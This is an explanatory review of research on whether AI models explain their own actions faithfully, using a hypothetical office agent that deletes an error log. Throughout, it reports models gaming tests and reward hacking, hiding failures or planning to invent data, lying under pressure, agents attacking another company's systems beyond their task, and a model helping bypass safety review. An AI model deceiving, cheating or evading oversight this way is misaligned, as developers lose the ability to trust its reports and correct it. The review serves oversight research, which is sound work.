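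4. **Verify.** A judge model checks whether the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

A thorough investigation costs about two dollars in fees for the investigator model, so a developer could afford to investigate a flagged action this way if the action recurs often enough to measure.

One investigation tested Gemma 3 27B on the function `randomNum(max, min)`, which multiplies a random fraction by its first number, rounds down and adds its second number. `randomNum(10, 2)` therefore returns a value from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma gave the wrong range, with the first number as the upper limit. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and left the arithmetic unchanged, Gemma made this error in only 1 of 30 responses.

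Other edits narrowed down the cause. Gemma made the error 57% of the time when the parameters were named "upper" and "lower", but only about 10% of the time when they were named "multiplier" and "offset". Removing the code around the function did not change the error rate, and adding a comment that explained what the two numbers did reduced it only to 73%. If Gemma had explained its mistake as a slip in arithmetic, that would have sounded reasonable, but it would have implied that renaming the parameters should make no difference. In fact, Gemma usually worked through the steps correctly and then contradicted them in its summary.

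In another, more serious case, a model had helped an employee covertly bypass a safety review and legal oversight. The investigator traced this to an instruction in the system prompt to be "direct, honest, and bold". A firm could easily write that instruction without expecting harm. Finding it is more useful than an admission of guilt because the firm can delete it and measure the behaviour again. Karvonen and colleagues picked this case by hand to illustrate the range of results, so it doesn't show how often such ordinary instructions cause misconduct.

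CHIVE also found causes that a model's chain of thought left out. When asked to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, Qwen3-8B chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, reasoning that it had been a big hit. The show was first on the list, and when the investigator moved it to the end, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30. Like the shoppers who praised the quality of the right-most stockings, the model gave a plausible reason and didn't mention the show's position on the list.

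### Predicting the effect of an edit

Karvonen and colleagues used these experiments to test whether the causes can be identified without a replay. A predictor reads a conversation and a proposed edit, and estimates the probability that the edit would change the behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. The score measures how well a predictor ranks edits that mattered above edits that didn't, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.814 from the conversation alone.

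Opus was then given access to one of three interpretability tools, which translate a network's activations into words. One answers questions about the activations, one describes them in sentences, and one breaks them down into labelled features. None of the tools helped Opus, which scored between 0.808 and 0.812 with them. They didn't help GPT-5.5 either, and two of them made Gemini 3.1 Pro's predictions worse.

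The tools usually detected both the detail that the edit would change and the behaviour itself, but their output almost never connected the two. In 479 cases where an edit did change the behaviour, the tool that writes sentences described the causal link in only three. Its output also misled Opus in one case, where a model looking up the goals that streamers set had entered the channel name "xqc", copied from a default setting in an unrelated tool. The descriptions of the model's activations mentioned famous streamers, so Opus wrongly concluded that the model had chosen a well-known name and that changing the default would have no effect. Opus had leaned towards the correct answer before it saw the descriptions.

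The same kinds of tool had helped investigators find traits that finetuning had implanted in models. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that an implanted trait stands out because the activations then contain concepts that are absent from the prompt. The cause of ordinary behaviour is normally in the prompt, along with many other possible causes. If the office agent deletes logs because of an ordinary line in its instructions, the developer learns little from a tool that finds "cleaning" in the agent's activations.

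Training was more successful. Karvonen and colleagues finetuned Qwen3-8B on roughly 37,000 examples and Qwen3.5-397B on roughly 40,000. Each example followed one of the model's own responses with a question about whether a particular edit would have changed its behaviour. Both models improved on new conversations, including some from an automated auditing tool not used in training, and did about as well on them as Opus 4.8. They also got better at recognising when a planted hint had changed their answer, though the training hadn't targeted hints.

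Large gaps remained despite the better average scores. When a user's stated opinion had changed the larger model's answer, the model reported this in only 11% of cases after training, up from none before. Before training, Qwen3-8B always predicted that removing the opinion would change its answer, so its predictions could not distinguish the cases where the opinion mattered. After training, it correctly identified 82% of those cases and wrongly reported an effect in 9% of the others.

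There was no sign that the training drew on a model's privileged access to itself. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same examples of how one of them behaved, and the other model predicted the effects of edits just as well. A developer with enough experiments on the office agent could therefore train a different model to predict its behaviour and leave the agent unchanged.

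Training models to explain their behaviour in free text gave mixed results. The larger model's accuracy at saying whether a hint had influenced it rose from 59% to 68%, but Qwen3-8B didn't improve. On new investigations, the trained models' explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones. The models had learned to confidently name specific edits that would supposedly change their behaviour, but they were often wrong. An office agent trained this way might tell its developer exactly which line to remove, but the developer would still have to remove it and check whether the behaviour changed.

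### Why the results conflict

Explanations from models without this training were no better. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B's ordinary explanations helped none of five predictors, ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Opus 4.8. But the same model had a normalised gain of 29% in Mayne and colleagues' study. Karvonen and colleagues ran it without a chain of thought, which could account for some of the difference. However, the Gemma models in Mayne and colleagues' study didn't reason before answering either, and their explanations were among the most useful.

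Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in the tasks. The medical and financial records present everything that could matter in a short list, and general knowledge of heart disease indicates which facts a model is likely to weigh. CHIVE targets behaviour that surprised a capable reader, so general knowledge is much more likely to suggest the wrong cause. A model that explained its answers by inferring a plausible cause, as Nisbett and Wilson thought people do, would do well on the records and badly on CHIVE.

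A developer who questions the office agent about a deletion is usually in the second situation. The deletion drew attention because it was unexpected, so the obvious explanation is less likely to be right than it would be for a routine decision. Mayne's positive results are therefore a poor guide to how reliable the agent's answer is.

Two further studies from 2026 show how much the measured benefit depends on the test. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" Observers saw a model's answer and predicted its answer to a follow-up question, with and without an explanation. When the observers were language models, explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points for a weaker observer and 15 for a stronger one. These observers could apparently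 decline to guess, so some of the gain may come from answering more often.

People gained much less from the explanations. The accuracy of 28 volunteers predicting GPT-4's answers rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, which could easily be due to chance, while their confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. One volunteer read that mail carriers have a less dangerous job than some others, inferred that the model would call police work dangerous, and abandoned a correct prediction. Accuracy rose by 6 points when the follow-up question added background facts, but fell slightly when GPT-3.5 had written the question. GPT-4 is an old model, but these results give developers reason to check whether an explanation they find illuminating actually helps them predict an agent's behavior.

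In Hong and Roth (2026), *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, three small open-weight models answered questions about short passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. Explanations written after the answer raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 3 to 4 percentage points, while chains of thought raised it by 18 to 24. But one model's chain of thought also helped predict the other models' answers. Llama's reasoning, for example, raised accuracy by 24 points for its own answers and by an average of 18 for those of the other two models. Most of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage, which would help predict any competent reader's answers. Because the follow-up was a different question about the same text, the experiment provides little evidence about whether the reasoning named the causes of the original answer.

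Hong and Roth also tried a method that doesn't rely on the model's account of itself. A program altered parts of the passage, measured how the model's answer changed, and reported which sentence affected the answer most. This report improved predictions by 10 to 17 points, considerably more than the explanations the models wrote after answering. A developer may likewise learn more from a few edits to the office agent's instructions than from its explanation the next morning.

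It is unclear whether a chain of thought is generally better than a later explanation for this purpose. Mayne and colleagues found that the Qwen models' explanations helped predictors more than their reasoning did. The explanations averaged 135 words and the reasoning 722, so the predictors may have had trouble finding the relevant part of the reasoning.

### Asking a copy that lacks the fact

A developer might ask the office agent, "Would you have deleted the log if you hadn't known that the manager would read it?" Christian and Mazor (2026) found that models answer such questions badly, in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They gave 65 decisions, such as whether to approve a loan or a promotion, to GPT-4.1 and the small Qwen2.5 7B. Some versions stated the person's race and gender, and others left them out. They then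 compared the log odds that the model would say yes, a scale on which 0 means yes and no are equally likely.

Stating race and gender moved GPT-4.1's answers by 3.85 on average and Qwen's by 1.34. When asked to estimate what they would have decided without knowing the person's race and gender, the models gave answers that were 9.24 and 5.46 away from the decisions they actually made without that information. Their answers were therefore closer to their uninformed decisions before they were asked to imagine being uninformed. Removing race and gender from the scenario and telling the model to forget the earlier version also left the model's answers further off than before.

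People also have trouble imagining that they don't know something, but a model can consult a copy of itself that hasn't been given the information. Christian and Mazor gave the models a tool for prompting a fresh copy of themselves. When the copy received a correctly edited version of the case, both models mostly adopted its decision, and race and gender no longer had a significant effect on their answers.

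The models were less reliable when they had to use the tool on their own initiative. When asked what they would have decided without the information, GPT-4.1 consulted a copy of itself in 35% of cases and Qwen in 8%. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender in its prompts to the copy, but 18% of them contained pronouns that revealed the gender, as did 65% of Qwen's. A developer would do better to write the edited prompt than to have the model write it.

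The method can also show when a model rejects its copy's answer. In 60 written disputes between the user and another person, the models consulted copies that didn't know which side was the user's. GPT-4.1 adopted the copy's verdict 83% of the time when that verdict favoured the user and 76% when it favoured the other side. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, but this is too strong, because the bias in the model's original judgement could also have affected how persuasive it found the copy's verdict. Still, the transcript shows that the model had an unbiased answer and rejected it, which a developer could not learn from the final answer alone.

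The office agent's developer could use copies of the agent in the same way. Each copy would see the same folder and instructions and choose which files to delete, but it wouldn't be told what the log contains or who reads it. If the agent deletes the log much more often than its copies do, the withheld information probably contributes to the deletions. This test takes far less effort than staging whole nights of failed work, but a copy that makes one isolated choice may behave differently from an agent that has spent hours on a merge.

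### Causes that resist testing

Counterfactual tests are harder to interpret when an action has several causes. Suppose the line about cleaning and the manager's deadline are each enough to make the office agent delete the log. Removing only one then changes nothing, so the test would wrongly count against an explanation that named it. The developer would have to remove both, and with ten possible causes there are 45 pairs to try. Gemma's coding error shows the reverse problem. It depended mainly on the names "max" and "min" appearing together, so changing either one removed most of the errors. An investigator who changed only one name could have concluded that it was the whole cause.

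An edit can also change more than the developer intends. Adding a sentence that says nobody reads the logs removes the manager as an audience, but it may also suggest that the logs are worthless and safe to delete. Karvonen and colleagues excluded edits that changed several things at once, effects they couldn't reproduce, and causes too vague to state clearly. Their main conclusions held when they put these cases back.

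Some behaviour is too unstable for any explanation to predict. Karvonen and colleagues mention a story whose main character changes from Sarah to Anna after a trivial rewording of the prompt. Mayne and colleagues estimated how much such instability had lowered the scores in their study. A predictor that knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would have achieved a normalised gain of 78%, compared with 36% for the model's explanations. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91% and 35%. Instability therefore accounted for less than half of the shortfall from 100%, at least on single yes-or-no questions. It could matter more in long tasks, where a small early difference can change everything that follows.

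Rare actions are the most serious problem for a developer concerned about harm. CHIVE investigates only behaviour that appears in at least 30% of responses. If the office agent deletes the log after one in a thousand failed merges, 3,000 replays of each version might produce only three deletions with the original instructions and none with the edited ones. Even if the edit made no difference, three deletions would all occur with the original instructions one time in eight.

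The developer can run far fewer replays by taking the transcript of a night when the agent did delete the log and starting each replay shortly before the deletion. The agent may be much more likely to delete the log from that point than from the start of an average night. But these replays keep everything that had already happened that night, so they can't show what led the agent to that point.

Other causes can't be edited out of a prompt. If training rewarded the agent for reporting finished work, changing its instructions won't remove that history. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a model that may have acted as it did because it suspected it was being tested, though it never mentioned the suspicion. A replay doesn't settle whether that was the cause, and may itself make the model suspicious. An explanation from the model would be most valuable in cases like these, where the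 developer is also least able to check it.

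## What models say when asked about a flagged harmful action

When a monitor flags the missing error log, the developer will probably question the office agent before staging any replays. The developer might ask whether it deleted the log, whether it knew this was wrong, and why it did it. Suppose the agent replies that it deleted the log, knew the manager would object, and was only tidying the workspace. The developer can check the admission by looking for the file, and the chain of thought from that night may show whether the agent considered the manager's reaction. The developer still needs a counterfactual test to find out whether the agent deleted the log because it was tidying.

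An agent's accurate admission of a deletion is little evidence that its explanation is also accurate. The agent can learn of the deletion by reading the transcript, which doesn't record the cause.

### Admitting the act

In *VirtualCrime*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) questioned eight models about crimes they had carried out in a text-based simulation. The prompts gave each model a criminal role and a goal, such as theft or kidnapping, and told it that it was in a simulation. Each model chose its own steps. After each run, the experimenters showed the model the log of its actions and asked it multiple-choice questions. One question listed three actions and asked whether the log showed the model producing all, some or none of them. Another asked whether the user had directed those actions or the model had initiated them.

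The experimenters varied what they told the model about the consequences. In some prompts they claimed that a user had acted on the model's output in the real world, and in some of these they added that complete records existed. In other prompts they said that responsibility depended on whether the user or the model had initiated the plan.

Six of the eight models acknowledged all three actions in 88% to 100% of runs under every prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 87.5% of runs with the neutral prompt, but in only about 35% with a warning about responsibility. The figure fell to 6.2% when the prompt combined that warning with the strongest claim that the crime was real. Refusals accounted for most of the drop, rising from 4.5% to 73.2%.

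Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given the same kind of log each time, so ignorance can't explain why its answers changed. The obvious explanation is that it was avoiding blame, but it may have been reacting to a prompt that looked manipulative, since it almost never rated the claim about the real world as credible. The experiment shows that its answers depended on something other than the log, but doesn't identify what.

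Refusing to answer was also a poor indicator of worse conduct. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused in 91.8% of runs even with the neutral prompt, regardless of which model's log it was reading. Tang and colleagues also measured how often each model used more force or destruction than its assigned crime required. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest rate, 23.3%, and readily acknowledged its actions. Haiku and Sonnet often refused to discuss what they had done, and their rates were 18.3% and 5.0%.

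The question about who initiated the actions is harder to score. Tang and colleagues treat "self-initiated" as the answer that matches the log, because the models chose the steps. But the experimenters had assigned the crime, so a model could reasonably say that the user directed it. The office agent's case has the same ambiguity if its instructions were to leave the workspace clean. No question covered why a model had used more violence than it needed.

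### Reasons for words that someone else wrote

Experimenters can test a model's explanation more directly when they caused the behaviour themselves, for example with a prefill. A prefill is text that someone places at the start of a model's reply, which the model then continues as if it had written it. An adversarial prefill is designed to draw out a reply the model would normally refuse to give.

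*Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) examines what ten models said when asked whether they had intended their harmful replies. In 6,767 cases, they said they had not. This is broadly right, because someone else had written the opening of each reply, but many of the reasons they gave were wrong. Some said they had misread the request, and others said the reply was a hypothetical scenario or a thought experiment.

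Some models blamed a malfunction in their safety systems. This explanation is harder to classify because the prefill had, in a sense, got past their safety training, but it still omits the person who wrote the prefill. Others cited their ethical guidelines, which explains why a model rejects the text now but not where the text came from. In the safest but least informative answer, the model said that it hadn't intended the output and gave no specific reason.

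These models could therefore be right that they hadn't intended something but wrong about why it happened. If the office agent says it deleted the log because it misread an instruction, that may be true, but its statement gives the developer little evidence of a misreading, because models give this explanation even when the real cause is a stranger's text.

### Knowing that it was wrong

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a task in which o3, a 2025 OpenAI model, had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Instead, o3's program found and returned the answer that the scoring system had already calculated, and stopped the system from measuring the real running time. Just after o3 had planned this cheating, METR asked it whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" in 10 out of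 10 trials.

o3's answer shows that it could recognise the plan as cheating when asked. The answer is weaker evidence that o3 had recognised this earlier, because the question may have led it to review the plan for the first time. An outsider shown the same plan could presumably have given the same answer.

The comments o3 wrote in the program are better evidence about what it knew when it acted. In them, o3 described returning the existing answer as a shortcut and noted that the grader's calls would have no effect. So o3 knew how its program would get a high score, although the comments don't show whether it considered this wrong. METR also examined 25 of o3's chains of thought, which OpenAI had selected partly with a program that looked for cheating. The reasoning in them closely resembled what o3 described openly in its output.

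On some other tasks, o3 reliably said that its actions did match the user's intentions. METR suggests that models might treat such tests as games where finding an unconventional solution is part of the challenge. If so, o3 could have known what it was doing and sincerely misjudged whether the user would mind. A developer who asks only "Did you know that this was wrong?" can't tell whether the model understood its action but misjudged the user's wishes. It would be better to ask the office agent whether it knew the file was an error log, and then whether it knew that the manager wanted to keep it.

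Models' advance statements about cheating were even less useful. METR reports that models could explain why cheating was undesirable and claimed that they would never do it. Yet an early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs across one set of tasks and more than 43 times as often on another, including in every run of one task. METR suggests that the difference arose partly because o3 could read the whole scoring program in the second set.

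METR added various instructions to one task, such as telling o3 not to cheat, and ran each version 20 times. The instructions had almost no effect. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of the 20 attempts. METR concedes that the story was somewhat contrived and that o3 might act differently if it believed the stakes were real. Newer models have replaced o3, but its behavior shows that a model can cheat even though it disapproves of cheating when asked before and afterward.

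### What a model leaves out when nobody asks

Most users will never question an agent about a finished task, so they depend on what it volunteers. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tested newer models on 120 coding tasks each, all impossible because of a contradictory test. A model could report the contradiction or cheat to make the tests pass.

| Model | Attempts in which it cheated |
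|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 |

The two Claude models reported the contradictory test in 238 of their 240 attempts. The other three models cheated 264 times and clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 72 of those cases, or 27%. When a model cheats and then reports that all tests pass, the report is literally true, as the paper points out, but it is deceptive because of what it omits.

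The office agent could mislead its manager in the same way by reporting that the workspace is clean. But an omission doesn't show whether the agent would admit or deny the deletion if asked directly. The 27% therefore measures how often these models volunteered the problem, and can't be used to estimate how often they would lie about it.

The same researchers also asked the five models about 200 written dilemmas and compared how often each said it would take a shortcut with how often it cheated on the coding tasks. They warn against reading much into the correlation, since five models are too few to pin it down and the dilemmas were not the same tasks as the coding problems. Even a strong correlation across models would not show that any one of them could predict how often it would cheat.

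A model may be open about cheating and still keep doing it. *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, by thezvi, discusses an OpenAI model that kept trying to cheat and deliberately told the user about it. A developer would much prefer this to concealment, but would still have to stop the cheating.

### Rewarding confessions separately from answers

Ordinary training can give a model an incentive to hide its mistakes. If a grader rewards the office agent for a finished ledger, admitting that the merge failed will usually lower its reward. OpenAI's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (December 2025) proposes to remove this penalty by grading the admission separately.

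The method has three steps.

1. The model completes its task and receives a reward for the result in the usual way.
2. A further request asks it for a confession, which is a full account of whether it followed the letter and spirit of its instructions.
3. The confession receives its own reward, which depends only on its honesty and neither raises nor lowers the reward for the task.

An agent that deleted the log and then confessed would keep any reward it had received for the ledger and get a second one for the confession. The method relies on the assumption that admitting misconduct is the easiest way to get the second reward. If writing a convincing denial were easier, the training would encourage denials.

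OpenAI's researchers trained GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it in situations the training had not covered. The tests looked for invented facts, failures to follow instructions, scheming and reward hacking. When the model lied or left out its shortcomings in the main answer, it often admitted doing so in the confession. Training made the confessions only modestly more honest, which suggests that much of their honesty came from asking for them in a separate step. By contrast, Li and colleagues' training on admitting false answers had turned constant denials of hidden objectives into near-constant admissions.

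Confessions are much better suited to showing what a model did than why it did it. A grader can check "I deleted the log" against the transcript, but it has no record of the model's motives to check "I deleted it because I wanted a tidy workspace" against, so it can only reward reasons that seem honest. Training on those rewards could make a model's stated reasons more convincing without making them more faithful.

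A missing confession is also ambiguous, because the agent may have hidden the deletion or may not have realised that it broke a rule. Rewarding honesty can remove a motive for hiding the deletion, but it can't make the agent aware of a violation it didn't recognise. A developer would need other evidence that the agent knew it had broken a rule before concluding that it deliberately concealed the deletion.

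If the agent's confessions lead to retraining that penalises it for deleting logs, that retraining again discourages candour, though less directly. METR similarly warns that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating also encourages cheating that the monitor can't detect. METR suggests that it may be safer, though harder, to fix the flaw in the scoring system that the model exploited.

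*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) illustrates a difficulty in grading confessions. In one of its tests, a model has to say whether its last response contained inaccuracies or omitted key facts. A grader then classifies the reply as an admission, a defence of the earlier answer, or neither. A refusal to judge the earlier answer counts as neither. However, the grader's instructions don't require an admission to identify the false statement, so if a model vaguely conceded that it had left something out, its reply could be graded as an admission. A developer questioning the office agent should ask which file it deleted and what the file contained, because the agent could give a general apology after almost any task.

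### Telling ignorance, confabulation and lying apart

Suppose the office agent says, "I didn't delete anything important." It may not know what the file was, or it may be confabulating or lying. The statement is the same in all three cases, but the surrounding evidence should differ.

| | Reasoning written at the time | Internal readings | Answers when the stakes or the questioner change |
|---|---|---|---|
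| Ignorance | Calls the file temporary, or never considers what it is | No sign that the model recognised an error log | Stay much the same |
| Confabulation | Doesn't contain the reason that the model gives later | May show other influences that the model doesn't mention | May vary, but not consistently in the model's favour |
| Lying | Contains the fact that the model later denies | Show recognition of the log while the model denies it | Become false when the truth is costly |

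None of these signs is conclusive alone. The planted-hint experiments found that chains of thought often leave out something that influenced the answer, so omitting a reason doesn't prove that the model had no access to it. A model could also lie so consistently that changing the stakes doesn't change its explanation. A flattering explanation can still be a confabulation, because a respectable reason is often the most plausible one.

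Ignorance was a more natural explanation for the behavior of older AI systems. METR gives the example of a system that exploited the scoring in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It had no general knowledge of boats or races, so it could not have known that its designers wanted something else. Modern language models can usually describe what their users want, so they are less likely to be ignorant of the rules in general, but they can still be unaware of a particular fact, such as what a file contains.

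*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which Blandfort and Pawar used as one of their tests of conduct, distinguishes a model's accuracy, or whether its beliefs are true, from its honesty, or whether its statements match those beliefs. A tester first asks the model neutrally what it believes, then pressures it to say something else. The benchmark treats a false statement as a mistake if it matches the neutral answer, and a statement that contradicts the neutral answer as a lie.

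*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes the benchmark's more than 1,500 examples, which fall into six categories. One category tests whether a model stands by a falsehood it generated earlier, as an agent might repeat a false report about the ledger. Another gives the model private facts in its instructions and encourages it to tell the user a false story. The tester needs no neutral question in that category because the instructions already contain the facts. A flagged action is similar when the agent can read its own transcript. If the transcript clearly shows the deletion and the agent denies it, the agent has either misread it or lied.

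Ren and colleagues found that larger models had more accurate beliefs but were no more honest. Most leading models of early 2025 did well on tests of truthfulness but still had a substantial tendency to lie under pressure. A model's good general knowledge therefore gives developers no reason to trust its account of its own misconduct.

The office agent's developer could use the same method. The developer would show the agent the transcript and ask neutrally what happened to the log, then do the same in a separate conversation but add that the firm replaces agents that hide failures. If the agent reports the deletion in the first conversation and denies it in the second, it can't be ignorant of the deletion. The developer should repeat both conversations many times. The developer could also show the transcript to a different model and say that another agent took the actions. If that model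 also misreads the transcript, the office agent's error looks less like a lie.

MASK's method works badly for testing a model's explanation of why it acted. The model may give the same false reason in both conversations because it has no other explanation to give. Its statements would then match its apparent belief, and the test would count it as honest. MASK can therefore detect some lies about reasons, but it can't distinguish a faithful explanation from a sincere confabulation.

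Changing a model's activations gives another kind of evidence. Ren and colleagues report that simple interventions of this kind improved honesty on their benchmark. If a model stops denying something after such a change, without being given new information, it probably had the information already. But the change might also make it more likely to confess to things it didn't do. When Macar and colleagues suppressed Gemma's refusals, it correctly reported injected concepts more often, but it also gave more false alarms. A developer who tried this on the office agent would also have to test it on nights when it left the log alone and count the false confessions.

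Reading a model's activations without changing them helps establish what the model knew more than why it acted. If a probe had reliably detected in other cases that the agent recognised error logs, its signal during the deletion would be evidence against a claim that the agent didn't know what the log was. But the agent could recognise the log and still delete it for an unrelated reason. The interpretability tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested had the same limitation.

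### How investigators explained the 2026 incidents

Investigators of real incidents in 2026 relied heavily on what agents had written while they worked. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an account of why the agents took part. It drew on about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw chains of thought, and on more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

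METR's account of the agents' motives is not based on questioning them afterwards. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that METR could not query because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. Even with access, METR would have been questioning new copies of the model that had only the old transcripts to go on.

The chains of thought gave METR good evidence about what the agents knew. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task. One noted this and continued, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it". It is hard to argue that this agent didn't know the limits of its task, and it gave its reason without being prompted by an investigator.

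The evidence about motives is weaker. METR used another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Each agent could receive more than one label. The model labeled 97 agents as seeking access to the scoring system or information about it, 89 as looking for solutions or other agents' transcripts, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. It classified the main motive as understanding the scoring system for about 60% of agents and finding solutions or transcripts for roughly 30%. METR says these two motives were often hard to separate, and that it didn't have time to check the labels carefully.

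GPT-5.6 Sol was also a questionable judge. Copies of it made up about 5% of the agents involved, and METR found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. One of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive. METR found no case of it lying but could not rule this out. The worry is realistic, because Anthropic reports that an AI agent in one of its simulations mislabelled transcripts to influence later events.

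In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some of the recorded results of their actions, though METR found only small, obvious tests of such falsification. The agents did not seem inclined to alter their chains of thought. That makes the reasoning more trustworthy than if they had written it to mislead a reader, but it can still omit causes of their actions.

Training may have been one such cause. A researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in some situations, which could explain why they accepted requests from their peers. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training. An agent that said it was helping its peers could have given its immediate reason accurately without explaining why it had that reason.

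OpenAI relied on written records again in September 2026. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a process for disclosing misconduct by the company's models, along with six reports. The clearest evidence of intended concealment came from summaries that models write to continue a long task. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, one agent that could not find some historical data proposed inventing plausible values and telling the user only if asked. Another noticed that its sources didn't match their labels and left an instruction not to mention this when continuing the task.

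These notes are stronger evidence of an intention to deceive than most answers to later questions. Each note records the problem and a plan to leave it out, which rules out ignorance and sincere confabulation. OpenAI detected instructions to hide mistakes or misconduct in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored while training GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 0.27% for GPT-6 Astra. These rates count only written instructions, so they don't show how often a model followed them or concealed something without a written instruction. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI's warning that the six reports don't show how often misalignment occurs.

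The agent's plan to tell the user only if asked is a good reason to question models directly. A user who only read the results would have had no reason to doubt them, but asking whether the values were real might have produced an honest answer. The agent could still have lied when asked, despite its plan.

People outside an AI company rarely have such records. METR's list *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 21 from the documents Anthropic publishes with its new models. It notes that public material on an incident is often very limited, which makes the incident harder to interpret. If a document contains only the model's later explanation, outsiders can't compare that explanation with what the model wrote when it acted.

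## How far a forecast or an explanation should change an estimate of risk

An answer from the office agent is evidence about whether it hides failures only if agents that hide failures tend to answer differently from agents that don't. The likelihood ratio measures that difference. It is the probability of the answer from a model that has the disposition, divided by the probability of the same answer from a model that lacks it:

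$$LR = \frac{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{disposed})}{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{not disposed})}$$

The developer multiplies the old odds of the disposition by this ratio to get the new odds. A ratio above 1 raises the estimate, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. The developer calls an agent "disposed" if it deletes the log after more than 1% of failed merges. The developer's starting estimate is a 10% chance that the office agent is disposed. Disposed agents say they would not delete a log to hide a failure 90% of the times they are asked, and other agents say so 98% of the time. Among 1,000 such agents, the answers would be as follows.

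| | Deny | Admit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disposed | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not disposed | 882 | 18 | 900 |
| All agents | 972 | 28 | 1,000 |

Of the 972 agents that deny it, 90 are disposed, so a denial lowers the estimate from 10% to about 9.3%. Of the 28 that admit it, 10 are disposed, so an admission raises the estimate to about 36%. The likelihood ratios are 0.92 for a denial and 5 for an admission.

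A denial changes the estimate of risk very little because nearly every agent denies that it would cause harm, including those disposed to do so. For a denial to halve the estimate, more than half of the agents disposed to harm would have to admit it. If all models deny it, as they did on PropensityBench, a denial leaves the estimate unchanged. Blandfort and Pawar therefore advise against treating "I would not" as reassurance.

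An admission changes the estimate more, but the agent is still more likely innocent than not. The result also depends on the starting estimate. If the developer had started at 1%, the same admission would have raised the estimate only to about 5%.

### When an admission is informative

The ratio of 5 for an admission depends on how rarely agents without the disposition falsely admit to it. In the example, they do so 2% of the time, while agents with the disposition admit to it 10% of the time. If both rates were 10%, an admission would not change the estimate of risk.

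Role-play can have this effect. If the prompt gives the model the role of a ruthless clerk in a story, its answer will probably be that it deletes logs, whether or not it would delete them in real work, because the answer describes the clerk.

A leading question can also make an admission weaker evidence. For example, "Most agents delete logs under pressure. When would you?" invites any agreeable model to admit that it would. If 50% of agents with the disposition and 40% of those without it do so, the likelihood ratio falls to 1.25, and an admission raises the estimated probability of the disposition only from 10% to about 12%.

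Training that rewards confessing could make admissions more or less informative. Suppose the initial estimate is 10%. If training led agents with the harmful disposition to admit their conduct 95% of the time, and agents without it to confess falsely only 1% of the time, an admission would raise the estimate to 91%. A denial would also become informative, lowering the estimate to 0.6%. But if training taught agents that confessing is rewarded regardless of the facts, and 60% of agents without the disposition confessed too, an admission would raise the estimate only to about 15%.

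A developer can't know which of these has happened without testing the question on models known to have the disposition and models known to lack it. Shenoy and colleagues' adapter gives a rough example. It drew out reports of deliberate underperformance at a rate of 33% from models that did underperform and 15.8% from other misaligned models. The ratio is about 2.1, so such a report would raise a 10% estimate to 19%.

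### Forecasts and explanations compared

| | Forecast | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| When it is available | Before any action, for any situation the developer can describe | After an action that someone caught |
| What the developer can check it against | How often the agent acts that way in the situation described | Replays with the stated cause removed, and reasoning written at the time |
| What the model can infer from the record in front of it | Little about itself, unless the developer supplies its past results | The act, its setting and often a plausible reason |
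| Motive to mislead | To gain permissions or avoid restrictions | To avoid blame, retraining or replacement |
| What a correct answer shows | Someone can predict the behaviour, though perhaps from general knowledge | The named factor affects the behaviour, though the model may have guessed it |

The developer can score the agent's forecasts before giving it any real ledgers. Scoring forty forecasts about situations that are easy to stage would show how far to trust its forecasts about similar ones. The scores would be weaker evidence about situations too dangerous to stage, since Naphade and colleagues found no reliable transfer from one kind of question to another.

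Explanations come from a biased sample, because the developer can ask only about actions that a person or a monitor noticed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the agent deletes 100 logs a year, 80 to tidy up and 20 to hide failures. It is more careful when hiding failures, so the monitor catches 40 of the deletions done to tidy up and only 2 of those done to hide failures. If the agent explained all 42 honestly, concealment would account for about 5% of its explanations but 20% of its deletions.

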